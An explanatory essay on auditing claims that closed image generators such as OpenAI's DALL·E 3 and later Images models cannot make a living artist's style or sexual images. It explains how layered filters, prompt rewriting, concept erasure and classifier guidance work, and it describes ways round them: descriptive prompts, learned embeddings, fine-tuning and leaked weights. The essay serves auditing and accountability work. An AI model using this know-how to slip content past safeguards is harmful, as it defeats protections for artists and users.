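# Verifying that a closed image generator cannot produce an artist's style or sexual content

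## Closed image generators and what removing a concept can mean

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description. What it can produce depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training on a large collection of images and captions. Some developers publish their weights. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) released theirs with *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, and the open Stable Diffusion models follow the same design. The developer of a closed generator keeps the weights private. Outsiders can use the generator only through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. Either way, they are using a service that also includes a chat model, prompt rewriting, filters and account rules.

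Developers of closed generators often promise that their products will not make sexual pictures or pictures in a living artist's style. Sexual content and an artist's style are both concepts, meaning things that a user can request and a tester can recognise in the result. The promise may refer to the service, the generator inside it, or the generator's training data, and a tester cannot tell from a harmless picture whether it holds for any of the three.

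### From the typed request to the displayed image

Marit Olvane is an invented example of a living, working painter. She paints harbours in flat bands of grey and orange, with figures too tall for their boats. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for an image of a ferry terminal at night in her style.

The chat model receives the user's text first, and the request may never reach the generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a language model that checks requests against policy before anything reaches the generator; requests that fail are refused. If a request passes, the chat model may still replace the user's text with its own, which is called prompt rewriting. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the language model GPT-4 wrote the prompts that the generator received, adding detail to vague requests and removing the names of public figures. The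 thinking mode described in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 adds more steps between the user and the generator, including live web search. So the user cannot tell whether the generator received a prompt about flat colour and tall figures with no painter's name in it, or Olvane's name plus three sentences on her palette that the chat model found online.

In the Images 2.5 service, a second monitor then checks all the text and any uploaded pictures before the generator runs. It also examines the finished image, and the user never sees a blocked one. With DALL·E 3, the system could also respond to a flagged image by running the prompt again with the generator steered away from sexual imagery, so the user did not always see the first image generated.

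An outsider sees the text that enters this chain and the image or refusal that comes out. They can't see the rewritten prompt, the result of each check or any discarded image unless the developer discloses them. A refusal message is weak evidence of which step stopped the request, because a service can show the same message for different steps.

### How the generator turns text into a picture

Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 3 are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. In the version that Rombach and colleagues built, an encoder compresses each training picture into a small grid of numbers, the latent $z$. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to it, in an amount that depends on a step number $t$, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step $t$ and an encoding $\tau(y)$ of the caption $y$. The weights change so as to shrink the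 average squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

*A-STAR* (2023) lists four steps for making a new picture: encode the prompt, draw a latent of pure random noise, run the noise-removing network over it many times, and decode the clean latent into pixels. The text influences every pass through the network's cross-attention layers, which compare each region of the unfinished picture with each part of the text encoding and mix in information from the parts that match. Because the text only guides the network towards images its weights can already produce, an edit can disrupt that guidance and leave the ability to produce those images intact.

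An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something in a form a network can use. *Solar Altitude Guided Scene Illumination* (2025) explains that in text-to-image models, a tokenizer splits the prompt into words or fragments, each fragment selects one row from a table of learned embeddings, and a text encoder then adjusts each embedding according to the others. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder typically comes from CLIP, a separate network trained beforehand (*Attend-and-Excite*, 2023). The table covers only a fixed vocabulary, but the network will accept any list of numbers of the right length. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) uses this to add new embeddings. Given three to five pictures of an object, an optimisation procedure searches for an embedding that makes the generator depict that object, without changing the generator's weights. The user can then place the embedding in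 a sentence like a word. Such an embedding might reproduce Olvane's style in a generator where her name no longer does. The embedding might also supply some of the style itself, because the method was designed to depict things that may not have been in the generator's training data, such as one person's childhood toy.

An autoregressive generator instead produces an image as a sequence of tokens, each representing a piece of the picture. It predicts each token from the text and the tokens before it, much as a language model continues a sentence. OpenAI (2025) described DALL·E as a diffusion model and the image generation in GPT-4o as an autoregressive model embedded natively in ChatGPT. An autoregressive model still uses embeddings, since its tokens also enter the network as lists of numbers, but it has no repeated noise removal for a text encoding to guide. The erasure methods described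 below are for diffusion models, so their results do not necessarily apply to autoregressive ones.

### Four reasons why no Olvane appears

The user asks for a painting in Olvane's style and gets an ordinary harbour scene or a refusal. One explanation is that the generator never learned her style because her paintings were not in its training data. Her name would then work like a random string of letters. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a diffusion model given a random string still tends to produce a coherent picture.

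Leaving Olvane's paintings out of the training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce her style. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Spiderman. A developer could delete every copyrighted image of him and retrain from nothing, and the new model might still produce something very like him, because generators combine what they have learned from other material. Photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, for instance, would still be in the training data. For Olvane, the remaining material would be exhibition posters in the background of street scenes, or canvases by her former pupils. A developer who widens the exclusion to catch these starts to remove ordinary images of harbours too.

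The developer may also have removed her style after the generator learned it. Concept erasure means changing a trained generator's weights or internal computation so that it stops producing a chosen concept. Lu and colleagues call the thorough form "destruction-based removal". In this form, the prompt still guides generation towards Olvane's pictures, but the network no longer assigns them a high probability, so it produces something similar, perhaps in the style of another painter of flat harbours.

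*TRACE* (2025) defines a model as knowing a concept if adding the concept's word to a prompt significantly changes the generated images, and defines erasure as complete when no distinguishable representation of the concept remains anywhere in the generation process. Cutting the link between the word "Olvane" and that artist's pictures is enough to make a generator stop "knowing" her by the first definition, but the erasure is incomplete by the second because the weights still contain everything needed to produce her style.

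In that gap, the artist's name no longer produces the style, but the generator can still produce it. Lu and colleagues call this "guidance-based avoidance", where the edit redirects the generator's guidance and may leave its underlying knowledge intact. Asking for an Olvane harbour by name gives an ordinary harbour, but a careful description, a learned embedding or a half-finished Olvane to complete might bring the style back. Some erasure methods leave the weights unchanged. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) steers each image away from the unwanted concept during generation, so anyone who can turn the steering off gets the original generator back.

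Finally, the generator may be able to imitate Olvane's style well, but the service may keep users from getting the pictures. It can refuse the prompt, remove her name from it or discard the finished picture. OpenAI documented such a case with DALL·E 3. It wrote that the model could imitate some artists when a prompt named them, and that it had therefore added a refusal and a blocklist for living artists.

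The last two conditions can be called suppression, meaning that the concept no longer appears under ordinary requests, although the generator may still be able to produce it. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that a concept's absence from the outputs "does not establish its removal from the model". A real service can also combine conditions, for example by using less training data on Olvane, weakening the link to her name and adding a filter.

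Sexual content is harder to place among the four than a painter's style. A developer can at least search the captions for Olvane's name, but sexual imagery has no single name, and its components (bodies, skin, bedrooms) appear throughout ordinary photographs. Bogen and colleagues observe that one could get rid of Spiderman by removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, but that this would remove far more than anyone intended. Removing nudity this way would probably cause even greater unintended losses, so "never learned" is a difficult condition to meet for any generator that draws people well.

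### When the surroundings change

On the day of a test all four conditions can give the same harbour. They come apart later, when something around the generator changes.

Filters are the easiest part to change, because a developer can adjust a threshold or a policy without retraining the generator. Safeguards can also differ between products that use the same generator. The Next Web reports that Images 2.5 is reaching users through ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and that OpenAI also offers its GPT-Image models through the API. In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that the API and ChatGPT versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes had different mitigations and could give different results. If testers can't produce a concept in ChatGPT, that is therefore only weak evidence that an app built on the API can't produce it.

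Fine-tuning means further training on a small set of new images, and some developers sell it as a feature. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which light fine-tuning brought erased behaviour back. But fine-tuning can also teach a generator a style it never learned. A buried concept takes less training to bring back than an absent one takes to learn, so telling them apart requires a comparison with a generator known never to have learned the style.

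A leak of the weights is the most severe case. The developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can run the generator without a chat model or filters and can search or retrain it for as long as they like.

| Condition | A filter loosens, or another product lacks it | A customer fine-tunes on Olvane's paintings | The weights leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style never learned | No change | The customer must teach the style | Nothing to recover, but anyone can teach it |
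| Style erased from the weights | No change | Depends on what the erasure left behind | Depends on what the erasure left behind |
| Style present, name disconnected | Requests by name still fail; descriptions may get through | The style probably returns quickly | A learned embedding may reach it |
| Style present, filters in the way | The style returns at once | The style is available unless filters cover the tuned version | The style returns at once |

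### Three kinds of claim, two kinds of access

A developer who wants to reassure Olvane could tell her that the service declines requests for her style. This is a refusal claim, a statement that the service declines or blocks certain requests or images. The developer could instead tell her that the generator can no longer imitate her. This is a removal claim, which is about the generator itself. Or the developer could tell her that it kept her paintings out of the training data, which is a training-data claim.

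None of these claims implies another. The refusal claim can be true of a service whose generator imitates her perfectly. The training-data claim can be true of a generator that learned her style from her pupils' work, and the removal claim can be true of one that trained on everything she ever painted. Bogen and colleagues also point out, using Spiderman as an example, that an output filter has to recognise what it blocks. A service that reliably blocked images in Olvanes's style by inspecting finished images would therefore need information about that style somewhere in the system, even if the generator held none.

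The research uses different vocabulary. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" only for eliminating the influence of training data, most plainly by retraining without it. They class edits to a finished model as output suppression, because such edits make a concept less likely to appear without guaranteeing that it never can. By their definitions, most of what developers and researchers call unlearning in generative AI is suppression. That is a fair warning about removal claims, since anyone who says a concept has been removed is promising that it can never appear.

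What an outsider can check depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send requests and see outputs. This works well for testing a claim that the service refuses certain requests, because the test runs on the service that people actually use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists this as one of the advantages of black-box access. It works poorly for testing a claim that a concept has been removed from the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that a black-box auditor cannot study input or output filters separately from the rest of the system, so the auditor cannot tell whether Olvane has been blocked by a filter or erased from the model.

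White-box access is the ability to inspect and run a model's weights and examine its internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. It lets an auditor run the generator with the filters off, search for a learned embedding and try fine-tuning. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that white-box access typically excludes the training data, so an auditor with every weight could still be unable to confirm that Olvane's paintings were never used. The auditor would need the data itself and records of how the developer assembled it, which Casper and colleagues treat separately as "outside-the-box" access.

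## Pinning down what the developer claims

A public statement about an image generator usually omits details a tester needs. "We don't allow images in living artists' styles" could describe a rule for users, a filter on the service or a limit on what the generator can produce, and each needs a different test. Before sending any requests, the tester has to restate it as a claim that a test result could contradict.

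### From a statement to a testable sentence

OpenAI's product page *About DALL·E 3* describes the generator as "designed to decline requests" for images in a living artist's style. For Marit Olvane, the invented harbour painter, a testable version would be "On the day of the test, ChatGPT with DALL·E 3 returns no image in Olvane's style when a user types a request that names her and asks for that style." This sentence specifies the product, the version, the concept, how the request is made and the outcome, most of which OpenAI's wording leaves open.

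The product matters because safeguards can differ between ChatGPT and the API, as they did with DALL·E 3. The version matters because policies change from one generator to the next. With the DALL·E series, OpenAI tried to stop users from getting any image of a public figure. About eighteen months after the DALL·E 3 card, it announced in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that the new generator would be allowed to depict adult public figures, who could opt out. A tester still relying on the 2023 policy would have wrongly reported those images as violations.

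New versions now come out quickly. OpenAI published its card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and launched Images 2.5 on 8 September, and its *Deployment safety* index page already lists a card for Images 2.6.

The concept must also be defined carefully, because a developer's public wording can differ from the rule inside the product. OpenAI's public promise covered "living artists". The Decoder, a news site, printed the instructions that ChatGPT received for using DALL·E 3, which barred the styles of artists whose last work fell within the past 100 years. They gave Picasso and Kahlo as examples, both long dead. If a tester had asked for an image in Kahlo's style and received one, OpenAI would have broken its internal instruction but not its public promise. A refusal would have shown that the wider rule worked on Kahlo, which is weak evidence about a little-known living painter.

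The main distinction between routes to an artist's style is whether the user names her or describes what her pictures look like. Bloomberg News tested DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT Plus for an article that also ran as The Star's *Dall-E 3 is so good it’s stoking an artist revolt* (2023). The service declined to work in living artists' styles, but detailed descriptions could still produce images that evoked certain styles. OpenAI had promised to decline "requests that ask for" such a style, which leaves open whether a description of flat orange harbours counts as asking for Olvane's. The 4o generator can also transform uploaded images, and the wording of its artist rule doesn't make clear whether it covers a user who uploads one of her paintings as a reference.

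The claim also needs to specify an outcome. "Refuses" and "blocks" describe the service, while "cannot" describes the generator alone. None of these words fits an outcome that OpenAI's recent products add. OpenAI explains in the Images 2.0 card that thinking mode is trained to turn a request that breaks policy into a harmless one. A user who asked for a forbidden picture would then receive a permitted one, perhaps without any refusal. If the test sentence were "the service refuses", the tester would have to record a failure even though the user never got the forbidden picture. A better test sentence describes what the user receives, as in "returns no image in Olvane's style", with refusals and substitutions recorded separately.

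"Designed to decline" also describes an intention, so no single failure can contradict it. The tester and the developer would have to agree beforehand on how many failures the promise allows. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports an output of more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and the API. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million images would occur about 3,000 times a week.

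### What OpenAI has promised about artists

The living-artist rule began as a rule for users. Eslinger (2023) reported in *OpenAI To Bar Users From Copying Living Artists, Atty Says* that OpenAI's deputy general counsel, speaking at a Berkeley law school symposium, said the company would soon prohibit users from creating works in living artists' styles, "even though it's not legally necessary". If OpenAI regards the rule as voluntary, it can also narrow or drop it when it likes.

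Four months later, the DALL·E 3 card turned the rule into a safeguard consisting of a refusal and a blocklist. OpenAI says the refusal "triggers when a user attempts to generate an image" in a living artist's style. It admits only that the model can imitate "some" artists, which doesn't establish that DALL·E 3 could imitate Olvane. The blocklist covers only the names someone has put on it, so if nobody at OpenAI had heard of her, her protection would depend on ChatGPT recognising her as a living artist.

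The passage gives no evidence that the refusal worked. Its only illustration is a pair of cat images, one from a prompt asking for a "Picasso-inspired" picture and the other from the same prompt without his name. OpenAI reported no test of the refusal for artists, although it had a suitable method. The same card describes a test of the public-figure safeguards on two sets of 500 prompts, one synthetic and one drawn from early users' requests.

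In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o's image generation. The passage on artists in the addendum to the GPT-4o system card is nearly the same as the one for DALL·E 3. The new generator is autoregressive instead of diffusion-based, but OpenAI found that it could also imitate artists' styles, and again applied the safeguard to requests.

The small changes in wording matter to a tester. OpenAI now called the refusal a "conservative approach with this version" while it learned how the creative community used the tool, which ties the promise to one release. The sentence about a blocklist is gone, but *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI said it still blocked artists' names in prompts. There is still no test of the refusal.

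Other statements from the same launch had a different scope. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update* quotes Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, as saying that company policies "prevent us from generating images that directly mimic any living artists' work". "Any" is broader than "some", but "directly mimic" is narrower than "in the style of", and an artist's "work" could mean particular pictures. Lightcap was talking about policies, although "prevent us from generating" sounds like a limit on the generator. OpenAI had just conceded in the addendum that the generator had the ability. In the launch post, OpenAI also advertised the model's range of styles, crediting training on "a vast variety of image styles" for its ability to create and transform images convincingly. When an executive's sentence and a technical document disagree, the tester should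 take the document's wording as the claim and ask the company about the rest.

The April 2026 card for Images 2.0 has no passage on artists' styles. OpenAI describes the safeguards as resting on the same foundations as those of the previous version, so the model may well still refuse requests for artists' styles, but OpenAI does not state in the card whether it does.

OpenAI's general *Usage policies* (2026), updated on 21 October with effect from 20 November, contain no rule on artists' styles. The closest rule bans attempts to infringe other people's intellectual property, and it appears in an item about breaking into systems and damaging property. If a ban on living artists' styles was "not legally necessary" in 2023, copying a style need not infringe anything, so this rule can't replace the older promise. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, guidance from July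 2025, also covers intellectual property but not style.

A policy document is a poor source for claims about a product, because it sets rules for users that the software may not enforce. OpenAI's 2026 policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards, so an outsider who plans to test its service has to consider whether the test would break those policies.

Anyone checking Olvane's case in late 2026 should start with the card for the version in use and ask OpenAI in writing whether the March 2025 refusal still applies. Otherwise, they may test the current product against a promise OpenAI no longer makes.

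### Studio styles and magazine styles

The Studio Ghibli images of 2025 show how much a narrow rule can leave open. OpenAI released the addendum announcing a refusal for living artists on the same day it launched the 4o image generator. Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the Japanese animation studio and whom many people identify with its look, was alive at the time. 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is ‘Insult to Life Itself’* describes how users flooded social media with pictures in the style of the studio and of Miyazaki as soon as the generator launched. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his profile picture to one.

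OpenAI explained the apparent contradiction by telling the press that it would "continue to prevent generations in the style of individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles" (Fortune, 2025). According to a Mashable report reposted by Tech Trends Global (2025), ChatGPT refused to turn an uploaded image into a Miyazaki-style animation, and OpenAI did not answer when asked whether Ghibli's films were in the training data. Users could thus get Ghibli's look by naming the studio, but a request that named Miyazaki, the man most responsible for that look, could fail.

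The distinction between an artist's style and a studio's hardly exists for a generator. A claim to have removed Miyazaki's style would have to cover his studio's films too, because a generator that has learned their faces, skies and colours can draw them whichever name appears in the prompt. A refusal claim can separate the two because refusal depends on what the user asks for. If Olvane had founded a print workshop whose members all worked in her manner, a user might get her harbours by naming the workshop, and OpenAI could still claim to have refused every request for a living artist.

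Reporting at the time blurred this further. The refusal was in the addendum on launch day, before the Ghibli trend began, and it didn't apply to studios, but Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, presented it as the end of the trend. The Decoder first reported that ChatGPT appeared to have disabled the Ghibli style. After further testing, it updated the article, *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, to report that some requests drew a copyright warning and others produced the pictures. The article suggests that the warnings may have come from the language model's own behaviour rather than a deliberate restriction. A tester who sent one request and got a warning would have concluded that OpenAI had a rule that it said it didn't have.

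A magazine's style works much like a studio's. May (2026), in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, reported that an investigation by Nieman Lab, a journalism site, found ChatGPT had been putting real cartoonists' names on imitation *New Yorker* cartoons. According to Srugim's *תופעה מכעיסה*, an Israeli news account of the investigation, generated images carried the names or pen names of more than 15 of the magazine's cartoonists. One was Brendan Loper, whose signature, BLOPER, appeared on a cartoon after a user had asked only for the *New Yorker* style. OpenAI added a warning to some such requests after Nieman Lab contacted it, but ChatGPT still produced images when the investigation was published, sometimes with signatures.

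Whether this broke OpenAI's promise depends on which of its statements is tested. The 2025 addendum makes the refusal depend on what the user attempts, and nobody had tried to get a Loper cartoon. The press statement of the same month is about "generations", meaning results, so a cartoon with a living cartoonist's signature may break it. But a signature doesn't establish that the drawing resembles Loper's, and the tester would still need a way to judge that. The signatures do suggest that the generator had learned from cartoons with those names on them. The magazine's spokesperson said that its owner's licensing agreement with OpenAI did not allow training on the cartoons, and OpenAI didn't explain how its models had learned the signatures.

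### What OpenAI has promised about sexual content

The sexual content that OpenAI says it restricts differs from one document to the next. In the DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI used "racy" for anything that could contain nudity or sexual content, and it counted nudity in a medical context among the outputs that broke its policy. In the 2025 addendum, it aimed to prevent attempts to generate "erotic or sexually exploitative imagery", with stronger safeguards against sexual deepfakes. An anatomical drawing would be a failure under the card but probably not under the addendum. The 2026 usage policies forbid sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and any sexualisation of minors, but they contain no general ban on sexual images of adults. An erotic drawing of two invented adults would therefore be a failure under the addendum but would not breach the current usage policies. The tester should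 use the developer's own term and definition in the test sentence, because "sexual content" is too loose.

OpenAI has also made guarded claims about its training data. For DALL·E 3, it says it "made an effort to filter the most explicit content". But it also loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery that it had used for DALL·E 2, and relied more on specific ones, such as a filter for graphic sexualisation. The broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of images of women, so loosening them reduced that bias as well as adding training data. The claim therefore covers only the most explicit material, and DALL·E 3 learned from more borderline material than it would have under the older filters.

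The card gives good reason not to read this as a removal claim. An early version of DALL·E 3 "maintained the ability to generate racy content", and OpenAI responded with filters, blocklists and refusals as well as changes to the training data. The steered rerun of flagged prompts would also have had little purpose if the generator couldn't produce sexual imagery. In the card for Images 2.5, OpenAI describes classifiers that "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive material, including sexual content involving a minor, which would be true if they reduced it by any amount.

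Most of the other promises concern what people get to see. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI describes protections that help keep sexual and other sensitive imagery of real people "from reaching users". Its own test counted violating images that the generator had already made. In the July 2025 guidance, OpenAI promises to remove realistic sexual acts from the public feed of Sora, its video tool. It could keep that promise even if every user could make such videos in private.

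### How many of these are removal claims

Sorted by kind, OpenAI's statements look like this.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Exact scope | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 card, 2023: artists | Refusal | Requests for a living artist's style, with a blocklist of names | No test results |
| DALL·E 3 product page: artists | Refusal; training-data opt-out | Requests for a living artist's style; opt-out applies to future generators | None |
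| DALL·E 3 card, 2023: sexual content | Refusal; partial training-data | "Racy" images; "most explicit" training material | Tests of the image classifier and of prompts likely to bring out racy images |
| 4o addendum, 2025: artists | Refusal | Requests for a living artist's style, "with this version" | No test results |
| Press statement, 2025: artists | Refusal | Individual living artists; studio styles allowed | None |
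| 4o addendum, 2025: sexual content | Refusal | Attempts to generate erotic or sexually exploitative images | Tests on two sets of adversarial prompts |
| Images 2.0 card, 2026: sexual content | Refusal | Images that break policy, before they reach users | One test across all policy categories, with no separate figure for sexual content |
| Usage policies, 2026 | Rule for users | Infringement; sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content | Not a claim about the product |

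OpenAI does not claim in any of the eight statements to have removed an ability from the generator. In both passages about artists, it says outright that the generator can imitate an artist's style. Anyone who tells Olvane that ChatGPT "cannot" paint like her is therefore promising more than OpenAI does.

The evidence column is also uneven. OpenAI published test results for sexual content, which the later section on filters evaluates. It published none for artists' styles in either card, so an outside test of that refusal would have no official rate to check against.

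The opt-out in the second row let creators withdraw their images only from the training of OpenAI's future generators. If Olvane had used it in 2023, DALL·E 3 would have kept whatever it had learned from her images. According to the Star's article, the process could be slow and cumbersome and might not stop a program from mimicking an artist's style.

These statements come from one company and don't show whether Google, Midjourney, xAI, Microsoft, Stability AI or Black Forest Labs promises more or less. Each company's statements need the same reading, product by product. A rule about one thing can easily be mistaken for a claim about another. For example, Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, last updated in June 2026, forbids artists' names and phrases such as "in the style of" in prompts for generative AI content. The rule applies to people who submit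 AI-made images to Adobe's stock library. It contains no promise about what Adobe's own generator, Firefly, can draw or which pictures Firefly learned from. A training-data claim about Firefly would need its own test sentence, specifying the version, the collections Adobe used, and whether those collections contained images from other generators. Such images could bring in an artist's style even if the collections contained none of the artist's own pictures.

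If a developer made a removal claim, it would read quite differently from anything in the table. The developer might say, "With every filter off, and whatever input it receives, the generator in this release produces no image that a panel of Olvane's dealers would attribute to her." By making this claim, the developer would accept a test that no outsider can run through an app.

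## Separating the generator from the filters around it

A claim that Olvane's style has been removed is about the generator alone, but an outsider's requests and the resulting pictures pass through the rest of the service. Suppose a tester asks ChatGPT a hundred times for a harbour in Olvane's style and gets sixty refusals and forty harbours without that style. Several layers could be responsible: the chat model, a classifier or blocklist that checks the prompt, a rewrite of the prompt, steering while the generator draws, and a classifier that inspects the finished picture. Each affects these counts differently, and some leave a trace that the tester can record.

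DALL·E 3 had all of these layers in 2023. For its later generators, OpenAI describes refusals, blocks and, in thinking mode, transformed requests, but no steering during generation. So the explanations a tester has to consider depend on the product and version.

### Refusals before a picture exists

The chat model is the first layer that can stop a request. OpenAI explains in the 4o addendum that safety training can make this model refuse to start the image generator. The tester then gets a written reply that the generator had no part in, so even sixty such refusals are evidence only about the chat model. The wording is also unreliable evidence of why the request was refused, because the chat model writes it and it need not match any rule, as the Ghibli copyright warnings suggested. The result can also depend on the account. OpenAI set tighter limits for users it believed to be under 18,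 so a tester should record the account's age details along with the prompt.

If the chat model lets the request through, other software checks the text. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used a classifier that estimates whether a message breaks policy and blocklists that search for particular words. A blocklist always produces the same result for the same text, while a chat model's response can vary between attempts. If Olvane's name triggers a refusal in all hundred attempts and the names of comparable painters never do, a blocklist is a plausible cause. But a chat model that recognises her name could produce the same pattern.

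Testers can learn more from the API than from ChatGPT. According to *Image generation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, a request that fails moderation returns the error code `moderation_blocked`. The error may also give the stage of the block: "input" for the prompt or an uploaded picture, "output" for a generated picture or a later check on it, and occasionally "unknown". It may add a broad category, such as sexual content or violence. The sample error in the September 2026 version shows a block at the input stage for harassment.

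These details are optional, and OpenAI withholds the classifiers' internal labels and scores. "Input" doesn't show whether a blocklist or a classifier blocked the request, or whether the problem was in the text or an uploaded picture. None of the guide's sample categories concerns artists' styles, so a blocked request for an Olvane might carry no label identifying the reason. OpenAI also advises developers to show users a generic message and keep the details for their own logs, so someone testing an app built on the API may see less than the app's developer does. Quota limits and server faults also produce errors, and a tester who counts those as refusals will overstate how well the safeguard works.

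The API's moderation setting can be "auto", the default, which applies standard filtering, or "low", which applies less restrictive filtering. Neither turns filtering off, and according to OpenAI's guide, all prompts and generated images are filtered. A refusal rate measured at "auto" does not apply to an app whose developer chose "low".

Developers can send a prompt directly to a named image model through the Image API, or use the Responses API, where a chat model receives the request first and calls the image generator as a tool. A test through one API is weak evidence about the other.

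### Rewriting the request

Prompt rewriting can lead the generator to answer a forbidden request with an ordinary picture instead of a refusal. When ChatGPT rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3, it removed public figures' names and described branded objects in generic terms. In one of OpenAI's examples, a request for the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey reached the generator as a request for "a professional basketball player" as a jockey. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called this "a stealth moderation system".

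OpenAI wrote that an early version of DALL·E 3 could "reliably generate images of public figures". To reduce such images, it added prompt rewriting, refusals, a longer blocklist and an output classifier. The finished images of jockeys who aren't LeBron James are therefore no evidence that the generator couldn't draw him, though a tester who saw only those images might have thought they were.

The same could happen to a prompt that names Olvane. If ChatGPT replaced her name with "a contemporary painter of harbours", an ordinary harbour would be a correct response to the rewritten prompt. If it replaced her name with a good description of her flat orange bands and tall figures, the generator might produce a picture in her style even if it had no link between her name and her work. The test would not measure what the generator does with the word "Olvane" in either case.

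Prompt rewriting disturbs a test even when the changes are unrelated to policy. OpenAI found that early rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that had none. In one pair of images, adding one word about a man's nationality also changed the blurred background. Repeated identical requests can therefore each reach the generator as a different prompt.

The rewritten prompt is the best trace of this layer. OpenAI's API reference includes a `revised_prompt` field in a sample response, filled with placeholder text. A tester should check whether the model under test returns a real prompt there and, if it does, save that prompt with each image. If the field still contains Olvane's name, the tester can rule out a rewrite that removed it. An empty field could mean either that the service didn't rewrite the prompt or that it didn't disclose the rewrite.

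### Steering the picture while it forms

DALL·E 3 could also change its pictures without changing the prompt. When the output classifier flagged an image as racy, the system sent the prompt to the generator again with a special flag. The flag switched on classifier guidance, a method that lets a classifier influence each noise-removing step. OpenAI describes its version as bespoke and gives no formula. In the standard form of the method, applied to this case, each step replaces the network's noise estimate with

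$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) - s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\log p(\text{not racy}\mid z_t)$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's estimate, made from the unfinished picture $z_t$, of the probability that the result will not be racy. The gradient $\nabla_{z_t}$ points in the direction that raises this estimate fastest. The noise level at that step is $\sigma_t$, and $s$ sets the strength of the push in that direction. With $s=0$, the formula reduces to the ordinary generator. With a larger $s$, each step moves the picture a little further towards one that the classifier rates as not racy. The generator's weights do not change.

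The tester sees only the second picture and records a harmless result. There is no error code for this, and a returned prompt would look normal. A second run takes time, but delay is poor evidence of one because a complex prompt alone can take OpenAI's current models up to two minutes.

OpenAI tested the launch version on prompts chosen to bring out unintended or borderline racy images and reported a rate of 0.7%. It published no rate for the early version on the same prompts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Steering was also only one of several changes between the two versions. The Decoder describes one of OpenAI's before-and-after pairs, for a harmless prompt about a person at a picnic. The early version produced an image of a muscular, almost naked man, and the launch version produced one focused on the food.

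This form of classifier guidance needs a diffusion model's repeated denoising steps. A developer could steer an autoregressive generator by changing its token probabilities, but OpenAI doesn't describe doing this in its system cards for 4o or the later Images models.

### Inspecting the finished picture

The output classifier is the only one of these layers that analyzes the generated picture. DALL·E 3's classifier for racy images combined CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, with a small model that converted those numbers into a safety score. OpenAI first trained it on images labelled by whether their prompts had been flagged, but those labels proved unreliable, partly because flagged prompts could still produce safe images. For the same reason, a blocked prompt doesn't establish that the generator would have drawn anything forbidden.

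OpenAI then cleaned the labels with another company's image classifier, setting the threshold by manually checking 1,024 images. It also made training pictures in which a racy image filled only a fifth of an otherwise harmless one, to teach its own classifier to notice small areas. When inspecting a picture, the classifier scored three overlapping crops and kept the highest score. On 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, detection rose from 1.6% to 78.1%. On a broader benchmark, the final version caught 88.1% of racy images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless ones.

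With 4o, OpenAI used a reasoning model trained on its content policies to inspect finished images. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI describes such a model checking the inputs too. Animated GIFs are harder to inspect than still images. *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (CIOL, 2026) reports that Images 2.6, which can make GIFs, launched on 4 November. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, reported from the accompanying card that the motion or order of the frames can create a violation even if every frame is harmless. OpenAI added controls for GIFs but acknowledged that such violations remain hard to detect. A tester who scores GIFs frame by frame could miss them too.

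An API error may clearly identify an output block by giving the stage as "output". Billing can also provide evidence of one. EmpirioLabs' *GPT Image 2*, a reseller's documentation for the model of that name, explains that the service withholds images flagged as explicit but still charges for them, because the check runs after generation. A charge without an image would therefore suggest that the generator had produced something. It wouldn't show whose classifier rejected it, since a reseller can add its own check.

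### What the chat model adds to the other filters

The 4o addendum allows a rough comparison between layers. OpenAI tested the service on two sets of erotic-content cases, one that people curated from adversarial testing and one that software generated. For each set, it measured the share of cases without a violating image and the share without an unnecessary refusal, first with only prompt and output blocking and then with the chat model's refusals added.

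| Test set | Safeguards | No violating image | No unnecessary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-curated, 364 cases | Prompt and output blocking | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Human-curated, 364 cases | The same, plus chat refusals | 97.9% | 88.4% |
| Automated, 927 cases | Prompt and output blocking | 99.0% | 87.5% |
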